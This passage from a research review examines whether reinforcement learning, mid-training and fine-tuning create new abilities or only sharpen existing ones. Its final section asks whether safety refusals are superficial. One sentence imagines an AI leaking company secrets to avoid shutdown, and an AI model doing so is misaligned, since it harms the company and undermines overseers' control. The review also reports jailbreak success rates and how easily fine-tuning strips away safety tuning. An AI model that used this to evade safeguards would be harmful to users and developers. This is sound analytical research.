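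I think it is fair to call what Llama learned a new skill, as long as "new" includes combining old parts. Llama had surely seen nested functions in computer code, and reinforcement learning may only have connected this with the newly learned names. The rise from 5% could by itself be sharpening, but the trained model's advantage in pass@k was large precisely on the problems where the starting model scored near zero even with many attempts. The kind of mistakes also changed. The trained model less often ignored part of the combination, and over half of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

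Yuan and colleagues use the result to criticise the pass@k studies. If a test mixes easy and hard problems, and the base model already solves most of them when given many attempts, the average score can hide real learning on the few it can't solve. They call this the "reranking illusion".

In mathematics, too, training a model on separate skills is apparently not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but still mostly failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not prepare a model for the combined task.

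*Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five calculations. This helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the models could do each calculation. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

### Shortcuts that appear late in training

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining as well. They trained a small model from scratch on chains of simple rewriting rules, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if the letter was correct. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

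The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that most of these shortcuts were valid and that none had appeared as a single step in the pretraining data. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many were wrong. It trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of steps common in failed attempts.

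With a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have solved the harder problems one rule at a time, so the gain was partly a shorter way of doing something it could already do. A shorter method is still useful, and people learn something similar when they get better at algebra. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After training, the model could find compressed solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

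The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the simple rules at around 12,500. These figures don't convert into steps for a larger model, but they are a reason not to treat a few hundred steps as the limit of the method. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that models trained for longer can solve problems the base model misses even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that changing the difficulty of the problems during training, known as a curriculum, can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

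The decline in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured is therefore a finding about particular runs in 2025, and it does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do now. It is hard to say how far the finding applies to the strongest current models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind them.

### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

Most comparisons begin with a finished base model, but Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during that training. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on one written solution per problem, and with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a large mathematics dataset that includes solutions.

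After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model never saw a written solution during this training. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores come from runs that worked.

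The effect of reinforcement learning depended on whether fine-tuning came first. Applied directly to a checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes from the preceding fine-tuning and isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a model that has already seen solutions to the same questions has less left to discover.

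I'm not sure the rise in pass@32 counts as expansion, though. If a checkpoint solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 10, its chance of success within 32 attempts goes from 3% to 97%, even though the original checkpoint would probably have solved the problem within a few thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts for some tests, and an early checkpoint with 2% accuracy needs more attempts than a good model before we can conclude that it can't solve a problem. The result does show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow what a model can solve within a practical number of attempts.

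Fine-tuning on written solutions can achieve more when there are many solutions per problem. OpenMathInstruct has about 23 per problem, and fine-tuning on all of them beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. But fine-tuning on either one or many solutions per problem lowered the model's scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left those scores nearly unchanged.

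On MATH, which has harder problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than the usual sequence. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a model four times as large, which started with higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning. They also tried adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to pretraining, which made the gain much larger. That text came from Olmo 3's mid-training collection and was mostly synthetic material, such as solutions to MATH-style problems.

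Even the original 50 billion tokens came from the collection that the Allen Institute assembled for OLMo 2's mid-training, so they weren't raw text in the sense that matters for the superficial alignment hypothesis. About 20% were mathematics, and some were instructions from Flan. A checkpoint at 4 billion tokens had therefore been trained on roughly 800 million tokens of mathematics. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can start early, but the model had been trained on this kind of data from the beginning.

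### What reinforcement learning needs to start with

Much of the disagreement goes away if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the state of the model before it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things in advance. One is whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each step of the solution when someone tells it which step to do. This gives three situations:

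| Complete solutions | Single steps | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Reliable | Amplification: accuracy rises much more than pass@k at high k |
| Rare or absent | Reliable | Limited by composition: both can rise, if the model sometimes succeeds |
| Rare or absent | Unreliable | Limited by missing skills: the model first needs mid-training or fine-tuning |

If a model solves the problems but fails at the steps they supposedly require, Qu suspects that the measurement is flawed. The model may be using another method or may have memorised the answers.

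Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The problems required two to four operations, and every version of a model had the same reinforcement learning after different fine-tuning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results on 150 new problems were:

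| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 18.0 → 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 89.3 → 100% |

In the second row, the model had mastered both operations but still learned nothing, because it never got a whole problem right and so never received a reward. With the same model, algorithm and task, the training looks like expansion with 100 combinations and much more like sharpening with 300.

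Gemma-3-1B, trained on F and G separately, also failed all 150 test problems before reinforcement learning, but its score then rose to 47.6%. Qu found in the logs that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes, which hadn't shown up on the test problems, were enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

This probably explains the conflict between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve*. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, and presumably more of the easier two-function problems it trained on, so it had successes to learn from. In *Select and Improve*, the models without practice on short chains may never have completed a long one.

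Qu acknowledges that only one of the framework's measurements, the availability of complete solutions, clearly predicted the outcome. Versions that had learned F alone and then 300 combinations improved under reinforcement learning even though they failed nearly every separate test of G. There is therefore no clear evidence yet that the second measurement helps predict the outcome.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a related result for a very simple network. The network gets a jumbled list of links that form two chains, plus a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Training that rewards only the correct end provably leads the network to walk along the chain link by link, as long as enough training examples start near the end. It can then handle longer walks than those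 in its training examples. Without such easy examples, even an exponentially long training run barely changes the network.

### Reweighting and its limits

Li and Liu, who separate bringing out abilities from creating them, give a formula for how far reweighting can go. If training maximises reward R but pays a penalty of strength β for straying from the base model p₀, the ideal result is

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

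Consider a base model that answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the model's accuracy to 96%. A large jump in a score can therefore come entirely from sharpening. If the base probability is one in a trillion, the same training raises it to about one in 45 million, which is still too low to notice.

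Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they attribute those abilities to whatever it is combined with, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. These help a model complete a series of unlikely steps and reach an answer it would almost never find by ordinary sampling.

Their formula describes a single adjustment of the original base model, but real training makes many small ones. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty in their main experiments, and training always samples from the current version of the model. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each right 3% of the time. It will solve the whole problem less than once in a million attempts, but a two-step problem about once in 1,100. If practice on two-step problems raises its success rate on each step to 60%, it will solve the four-step problem 13% of the time. The model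 can make this improvement through small adjustments, without search or tools, if it starts with easier problems. Yuan and colleagues' model, which trained on pairs and improved on combinations of four, may have learned in roughly this way.

Whether an answer is within a model's reach can change during training, so comparing the first and last checkpoints may show expansion even if every step was sharpening.

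### Why mid-trained models tend to show sharpening

If a base model has trained on worked solutions, ordinary tests leave little room for reinforcement learning to expand the set of problems it can solve. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so training could raise that figure by at most 3.8 points, while its single-attempt accuracy could rise by more than 60. Yuan and colleagues suspect that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities comes from cases like this, where the base model had seen similar problems and didn't need to learn anything new.

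Bansal and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. In their experiments, sharpening appeared when the model had studied written solutions before reinforcement learning, and a base model may already have studied such solutions during mid-training. But their fine-tuning used the same questions as the later reinforcement learning, while mid-training mixes solutions with other text. Studies that vary the mid-training and keep the reinforcement learning fixed can test directly whether mid-training has the same effect.

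Where one starts counting also matters. Here is an invented example of one hard problem:

| Checkpoint | Success per attempt | Chance of success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-one checkpoint | 1 in a million | 0.03% |
| Base model, after mid-training | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 70% | Nearly 100% |

Training as a whole expanded what the model could do, and nearly all of the expansion happened in mid-training. The last two rows do show sharpening, but it would be wrong to conclude that the ability came from pretraining. Yue and colleagues' results, like Wang and Heckel's, can't show that the ability came from raw text, since most of their base models were also from the Qwen2.5 family.

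Mid-training doesn't always favour sharpening, though. If the base model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Practising the component steps or shorter versions of the problem can help the model solve it occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Qu therefore describes mid-training as preparation for reinforcement learning, and suggests that developers choose its data for the successes it makes possible later, even if the base model's scores hardly change.

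## Whether it matters at which stage the same data is used

The example of Lab A and Lab B assumes that the labs end up with identical models, although one uses the worked solutions in mid-training and the other uses the same solutions in post-training. If real training works that way, the two stages differ only in name, and reading the hypothesis by stage depends only on how each lab labels its training. If order matters, moving data from one stage to the other changes the model as well as the label.

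The experiment with 100,000 invented people gives some reason to think that order matters. When each person had a single fixed biography, questions about half of the people helped a lot if they were mixed in with the biographies, but hardly at all if they came afterwards.

An ideal test would give two copies of a model the same data at different points in training, with everything else held constant. This is hard to do because researchers who move data from fine-tuning to pretraining usually also change the number of tokens, the learning rate, the general text mixed with the data and how often the model sees each example.

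### Whether a late starter catches up

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained four models with 8 billion weights from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. One model saw only web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers replaced a fifth of that text, or about 200 billion tokens. The worked answers came from a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens, from a small collection of 1.2 million long solutions by strong models, or from both. All four models then had the same fine-tuning on the small collection. These are their average scores:

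| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, then twice as much fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both collections | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning are harder, so the scores in the last column are lower. With twice the fine-tuning, the late starter gained about 4 points and still finished 3.3 points behind the weakest early starter. Akter and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points, but their baseline seems to average over several fine-tuning datasets. They conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a weak foundation.

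But the late starter had much less reasoning data to catch up with. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples. If they averaged about 10,000 tokens, like those in the small collection, they came to about 48 billion tokens, and doubling added another 48 billion. The early starters had already been trained on 200 billion. Pretraining on the small collection must also have repeated it about 15 times, since its 1.2 million solutions contain only about 12 billion tokens. The experiment shows that doubling the fine-tuning data isn't enough to catch up, but it doesn't rule out that a larger amount would be.

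About three quarters of the remaining 3.3-point gap also comes from a single programming test, on which the weakest early starter scored 24.8% and the late starter 14.6%. On science questions, the late starter scored slightly higher.

Some of the scores probably reflect how often a model gave a usable answer more than its ability. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. After fine-tuning, the late starter scored 15.9%, and the model pretrained on the small collection scored 8.5%. Scores that far below chance suggest that many responses contained no usable answer.

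Akter and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the late starter and the strongest early starter, and report that the gap between them kept widening. But on the eight tests that the paper gives for both stages, the gap narrowed a little, from 20.8 points to 18.7, which is still very large. On the 2024 AIME, the early starter got 45.2% and the late starter 12.3%.

The paper's most interesting result may be that the large collection worked better than the small one in pretraining but far worse in fine-tuning. The three early starters averaged 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large collection and 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small one. Doubling the amount of data from the large collection lowered mathematics scores by about 5 points. Answers in that collection average only about 550 tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on just the 2% with answers over 4,096 tokens, its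 score rose from 32.8 to 42.7.

Akter and colleagues think that long solutions teach more about multi-step reasoning. Another explanation fits the superficial alignment hypothesis rather well. The last stage may largely determine how much a model writes before it answers, and a model that has just trained on short answers will write short answers, whatever it learned before.

### Equal totals and different starting times

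Liu and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens. In the control runs, all of this was web text. In the others, specialised data replaced part of the web text from some point on. They then fine-tuned every model on the same datasets and measured its loss on held-out examples. These are the losses for the largest model:

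| Mixed into the web text | Python code | GSM8K | LIMA's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |
| Code (20%) | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 |
| Mathematics (12%) | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 |
| Flan instructions (5%) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |

Early code and early mathematics each helped in their own domain. A fall of 0.286 in the loss means the model gave each correct token about a third more probability on average, which is a large improvement. The instructions made no difference, even to LIMA's examples, where one might have expected them to help.

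That is less surprising given that the mixes weren't comparable. The code started after about 13 billion tokens of training and totaled roughly 23 billion tokens by the end, while the instructions started after about 84 billion and totaled roughly 2 billion. The loss on LIMA's examples also averages over every word of the prompts and answers, so it would barely change if a model became more inclined to answer at all.

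Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a bridge between pretraining data and fine-tuning data. They measured how similar the datasets are in the tokens they use, and defined the advantage of a mix M for a target dataset T as

advantage = similarity(M, T) − similarity(web text, T)

For the smallest model, this simple measure correlated strongly (r = 0.87) with how much the mix helped.

They also give a mathematical reason why a bridge might protect what a model already knows. Let J_P be the loss on general text, J_T the loss on the fine-tuning data, θ₀ the weights when fine-tuning starts and η the learning rate. Under standard smoothness assumptions, fine-tuning raises J_P by at most

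−η · Σ ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + L · η · (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

where L limits how sharply J_P can bend and J_T* is the lowest loss possible on the fine-tuning data. The sum runs over the steps of fine-tuning. It keeps the bound low when both kinds of data push the weights in the same direction. The other term is the work that fine-tuning has left to do, and mid-training can do some of that work in advance. The measurements agree with this. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the largest model's loss on web text was 3.018 with early mathematics and 3.134 without it.

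Fine-tuning also changed the mid-trained models less, especially in the last layer, although the fine-tuned models had similar internal activity with or without mid-training. This complicates the use of small changes during tuning as evidence that alignment is superficial, because in these models earlier training on similar data had made the changes smaller.

The experiments on timing used code and the two smallest models. A mix with 80% code gave the best results when the code was added early, but did much worse than a 10% mix when it was added after 105 billion tokens. A larger share of code didn't make up for a later start. Results were best with 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, worse with 20% starting at 63 billion, and worst with 30% starting at 84 billion. Those runs contained about 9, 13 and 13 billion tokens of code respectively, so the run that started earliest did best despite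 having the least code.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as training goes on. But they lowered the learning rate throughout each run, and by 105 billion tokens it was about a tenth of its peak. Late data therefore moved the weights much less than early data did, whatever state the model was in. This could explain why late code helped less, though it doesn't obviously explain why a large share of late code did worse than a small one.

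The learning rate complicates another of their comparisons. For the model with 160 million weights, mixing in 20% code from an early point gave a loss of 2.134. Switching entirely to code after 83 billion tokens gave a loss of 2.219, even though that run contained about twice as much code. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the general text kept in the mix. But the mixed run also introduced code much earlier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this earlier start from that of keeping general text.

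### One corpus, two procedures

A comparison in Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, looks like the strongest evidence that the stage matters. Qwen3-4B's base model wrote reasoning and answers for about 185,000 prompts. Roughly a quarter of the prompts were harmful, and the rest were ordinary instructions, questions and mathematics problems. After a larger model had filtered the results, the researchers used the same reasoning data either for fine-tuning or for what they call safety mid-training. They tested the models on harmful requests, some of them disguised, and counted how often an attack succeeded:

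| Training after the base model | Successful attacks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the corpus | 22.8% | 68.9% |
| Mid-training on the corpus | 7.5% | 74.7% |
| Mid-training on the corpus, then ordinary fine-tuning | 5.4% | 74.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that mid-training makes the same data more effective, but using the data earlier can't explain the difference between the 22.8% and the 7.5%. Both figures come from runs that started at the same checkpoint, Qwen3-4B's finished base model, and had no further training afterwards.

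The difference has to lie in the procedure. Zhao and colleagues' mid-training penalised errors on every token, including those of the prompt, and cut the text into chunks of fixed length. Otherwise it looks a lot like fine-tuning. The reasoning data was in Qwen's chat template, and the mix contained none of the general web text that Liu and colleagues treat as characteristic of mid-training. Qwen's developers had also finished training the base model long before. The experiment shows that two ways of training on the same corpus can have very different effects, but we can't learn much from it about whether the stage matters.

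The fine-tuning run may also have used unsuitable settings. Elsewhere in the same paper, fine-tuning the same base model on about 10,000 examples of its own reasoning, half of them about safety, reduced the attack success rate to 10.8%. The run compared with mid-training used eighteen times as many examples of a similar kind but did much worse, which would be odd if the settings suited both runs. Compared with the 10.8% result, mid-training's advantage is about 3 percentage points instead of 15.

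Most of the improvement in safety from fine-tuning came without any safety data. Attacks succeeded 34.1% of the time against the untuned base model, and 13.6% of the time after fine-tuning on examples that included no harmful requests. These general examples may still have taught some caution, because they followed the same pattern of reasoning, which considers the consequences of an answer.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that safety lasts better if a model learns it in mid-training. After mid-training on the full corpus, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time when fine-tuning used only general examples, compared with 5.5% when half of the examples were about safety. With two other corpora, also used before fine-tuning, leaving out the safety examples raised the success rate more, from about 7.5% to 17.3% and 14.5%. Teaching safety before fine-tuning is therefore not enough by itself to make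 it last.

The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret. Removing the safety prompts and rewards lowered the ordinary base model's safety score by 13.2 points and the mid-trained model's by only 1.4. The ordinary base model had no other safety training, so it was bound to lose more. Testing whether early safety training lasts longer than late safety training would require fine-tuning the base model on the full corpus with good settings, then giving it and the mid-trained model the same general training.

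### Agents that fix software

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training on much larger models, with 30 billion and 120 billion weights, about a tenth of which are used for each token. Most of the data was natural material from software projects, such as whole code repositories and proposed changes with their discussions. A tenth was records of AI agents at work, and a fifth was text from pretraining, included to help the models retain what they had learned. The researchers then gave models with and without mid-training identical fine-tuning on other agent records.

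With 500 billion tokens of mid-training, the smaller model's score rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 55.8% to 62.8% on a version with more programming languages. The larger model's score rose from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, but fell by a point or two on two other tests. Each comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

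They also varied the amount of fine-tuning in an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens of mid-training, which allows a rough check on catching up:

| Smaller model | Test | 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning | 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| With mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| Without mid-training | Several languages | 48.6% | 55.9% |
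| With mid-training | Several languages | 56.8% | 59.6% |

On the test with several languages, the late starter with triple the fine-tuning did almost as well as the mid-trained model with short fine-tuning. So tens of billions of extra tokens can close much of the gap for a late starter. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, mid-training made little difference until the model had also had the longer fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues say that the longer fine-tuning was close to the point where more of it stopped helping, which suggests that the late starter would not have closed the remaining gap with more fine-tuning.

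These results don't show whether the stage itself mattered, because the researchers didn't try using the mid-training tokens for longer pretraining or fine-tuning instead. Their tests do suggest that most of the gain came from the agent records, the part of the mix that most resembled the fine-tuning data. After the longer fine-tuning, 100 billion tokens of mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score by nearly 4 points with those records and by less than a point without them.

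Details of the procedure mattered at least as much. Agent records contain long outputs from tools, such as error logs. When the researchers trained the model to predict these outputs as well as the agent's own actions, it scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning, compared with 37.8% when it learned only from the actions. Both versions used the same dataset at the same stage, yet the difference between them was larger than any effect the researchers found on this test from adding mid-training with the standard setup. The learning rate mattered too. At the highest rate they tried, the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 79.7% to 61.7% during mid-training, even though a fifth of the mix was old pretraining data.

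Singhal and colleagues plan to move more reasoning and chat data from post-training into mid-training, partly because very long fine-tuning can leave a model with less to gain from reinforcement learning. If other developers do the same, base models will account for a growing share of what assistants can do, and the hypothesis, read as a claim about training stages, will seem better supported.

### Worked solutions or practice

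Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, compared mid-training with reinforcement learning using a fixed amount of compute. They trained small models, with 100 million weights, on artificial word problems about places like zoos and schools, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. They measured each problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needed. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

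Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used problems with 11 to 14 operations for mid-training on worked solutions, for reinforcement learning, or for some of each. They converted the cost of reinforcement learning into training tokens with

T = (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems, r = 6 is the number of attempts at each and L = 2,048 is the length of an attempt in tokens. One problem then costs about 20,500 tokens, as much as ten worked solutions of the full length.

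For new problems with 11 to 14 operations, models did best with most of the budget on mid-training and a fifth on reinforcement learning. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered, they did best with four fifths on reinforcement learning. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. Mid-training on worked solutions seems to be a more efficient way to learn a given level of difficulty, while practice through reinforcement learning seems to help more with going beyond it.

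The budgets may not be equal. The run with only reinforcement learning had 100 rounds with a batch size of 1,024. If that means 1,024 problems per round, the formula gives about 2.1 billion tokens, while the run with only mid-training used 1 billion. In that case reinforcement learning had the larger budget and still did worse on the problems in the training range.

Zhang and colleagues' mid-training was more pretraining on harder problems, with no general text, and could equally be called supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore compares learning from solutions with learning from practice, and gives little evidence about whether solutions work better in mid-training or in fine-tuning.

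Another of their experiments bears more directly on order. They kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied the pretraining data. Pretraining covered one setting thoroughly, with problems of up to 20 operations, but included only two-operation problems in the other. When these simple problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning on both settings failed to make the model good at the rarer one. When they made up 1%, or about 100 million tokens, reinforcement learning made the model good at even 20-operation problems in that setting.

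*OctoThinker* (2025) found something similar in ordinary language models. According to Zhang and colleagues, it showed that Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning can do about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. This makes it less likely that Llama's weak response to reinforcement learning comes from its architecture. Akter and colleagues point out that the mid-training data was mostly mathematics, which makes it hard to tell whether its amount, difficulty or variety was responsible.

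*LIMO* (2025) kept the fine-tuning data fixed and changed the model instead. Fine-tuning an older and a newer Qwen model on the same few hundred reasoning examples led to very different scores. So few examples can't have taught the newer model most of its mathematics, so it must have learned much of it before fine-tuning. This supports the view that the training stage matters, but the two Qwen generations differ in far more than mid-training. The newer model may have learned its mathematics from more web pages, from better ones or from worked solutions, and the comparison doesn't show which.

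### Skills that may come too late

Some researchers think that certain skills are nearly impossible to add after pretraining. Allen-Zhu argues this in Part 4.2, a later, solo-authored paper in the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's study of invented biographies. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, then tested these base models on what may be the simplest two-step question.

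The prompt gives the birth years of three people. Three more statements each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of one of the new people. Picking one of the three years at random would be right a third of the time, and nearly every model scored within 5 points of that. The best models, standard transformers with 8 billion weights, got about half of the questions right, but they mostly lost this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

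The models got almost everything right when the prompt stated the birth year directly, so they could answer in the required form but had trouble with the extra step. They learned surprisingly little of it from a trillion tokens of good text, which counts against the idea that raw text alone supplies every basic skill an assistant needs. But a larger model with more text might well do better, since the two-step ability was just beginning to appear at the largest size.

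Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple reasoning examples into pretraining well before the first trillion tokens, arguing that later stages would otherwise have to reshape a model that has already absorbed most of its knowledge. But Part 4.2 didn't fine-tune any of these models on two-step questions, so it can't show that such fine-tuning would fail.

The evidence for that comes from earlier parts of the series. One of them pretrained a model only on error-free mathematics solutions and then tried to teach it to correct mistakes. Training a small adapter failed. Fine-tuning all the weights worked only if it went on for about as long as pretraining.

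Yuan and colleagues' work suggests the opposite, since their Llama model learned to combine functions entirely in post-training. But its earlier training data probably included code with nested functions, so it didn't have to learn the skill from scratch, unlike the model in the error-correction experiment. Both results are compatible with the view that late training can build on a rudimentary skill but is slow to create a new one.

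### What is left of the reading by stage

Akter and colleagues' models come close to a real version of the two labs. On two mathematics tests, the paper gives scores both before and after the same fine-tuning:

| Test | Reasoning data in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before as a share of after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 59.7% | 81.2% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Both collections | 85.1% | 92.8% | 92% |
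| MATH-500 | None | 34.6% | 69.9% | 49% |
| MATH-500 | Both collections | 59.6% | 90.9% | 66% |

The same fine-tuning added 21.5 points on GSM8K to one model and 7.7 to the other. Someone who looked only at the second model would conclude that post-training contributes little to school mathematics. These gains only roughly measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the models were tested with worked examples in the prompt before it and with a different test program afterwards.

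The model with early data finished well ahead on both tests, whereas Lab A's and Lab B's models ended up equal. But the early-data model had also trained on far more reasoning data in total, so this doesn't prove that order matters. Liu and colleagues' small models are better evidence, because starting early with less code beat starting late with more. The learning rate changed during training, though, so it is uncertain how much of that advantage came from the early start itself.

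If order matters, it is harder to say how much of an ability a model learned in each stage. Suppose that using data early or late raises a score by 10 points, and using it at both stages raises it by 35. The other 15 points come from the combination, and no rule for dividing them between the stages is obviously right. Zhang and colleagues' rarer setting is an extreme case. The few simple problems in pretraining didn't teach the model to solve problems with 20 operations, and reinforcement learning couldn't teach this skill without them. It makes little sense to ask whether that ability came "almost entirely" from one stage.

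To test the reading by stage, researchers have to fix the line between pretraining and post-training before the experiment, by a token budget or a named checkpoint, and keep it there whatever the model learns. Allen-Zhu would call fine-tuning "continued pretraining" if it can teach a missing skill only by running for as long as pretraining. That is a reasonable way to describe how much training a skill takes, but relabeling successful post-training as pretraining whenever it runs long enough makes the reading by stage impossible to refute.

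## Whether values and refusals are superficial too

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about knowledge, capabilities and format, and an assistant's values don't clearly belong to any of these. A value here means a tendency to choose one action over another when the model could take either. Two models might know the same company secrets and write equally polished emails, while only one would leak the secrets to avoid being shut down.

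A refusal combines a format, the words "I can't help with that", with the capability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether the model refuses is closer to a value. Models can have some of this before post-training, since even the original LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests in one test.

Asking whether a base model can already produce a behavior is of little use for values. If the model sometimes picks the good option and sometimes the bad one, it can already produce both, and training can only change how often it picks each. A more useful question is whether a model keeps choosing well in unfamiliar situations and after further training.

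### A narrower hypothesis about safety

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, proposed a version of the hypothesis for refusals. It starts from a model that can fulfil harmful requests. They propose that safety training teaches the model to choose whether to fulfil or refuse them, and gives it a few stock ways to refuse. They treat the choice as a yes-or-no classification, which is much simpler than learning a system of ethics.

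To test this, they compared a model's internal activity on a harmful request alone with its activity on the same request followed by the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer. In safety-tuned models, the activity on the request alone was closer to the activity with the refusal. They also disabled parts of the network to see what safety depended on, and just 1.3–1.4% of its units mattered only for safety. Freezing about 7.5% of the network during later fine-tuning helped models stay safe while they learned new tasks.

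Li and Kim don't regard this as proof. A small part of a network can control a decision that depends on much of the rest. The units that tip a model towards refusing would be useless if the model couldn't recognise harmful requests, and these experiments don't show when it learned to recognise them.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested whether refusals depend on reasoning. The researchers switched off the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) that mattered most for reasoning. Performance fell sharply on reasoning tasks but hardly changed on the safety task. They conclude that current safety alignment is largely superficial. However, they also found that the safety task was much easier than the reasoning task, which may be why performance on it hardly changed.

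Other evidence also suggests that safety tuning is superficial. A new output layer alone recovered nearly all of the safety gain from tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) note in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that later fine-tuning can easily undo safety tuning.

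Refusals may be superficial because of current methods rather than because of something inherent to language models. Li and Kim (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* that developers have relied on models to infer the safety task implicitly, and that training them on it explicitly makes refusals more robust.

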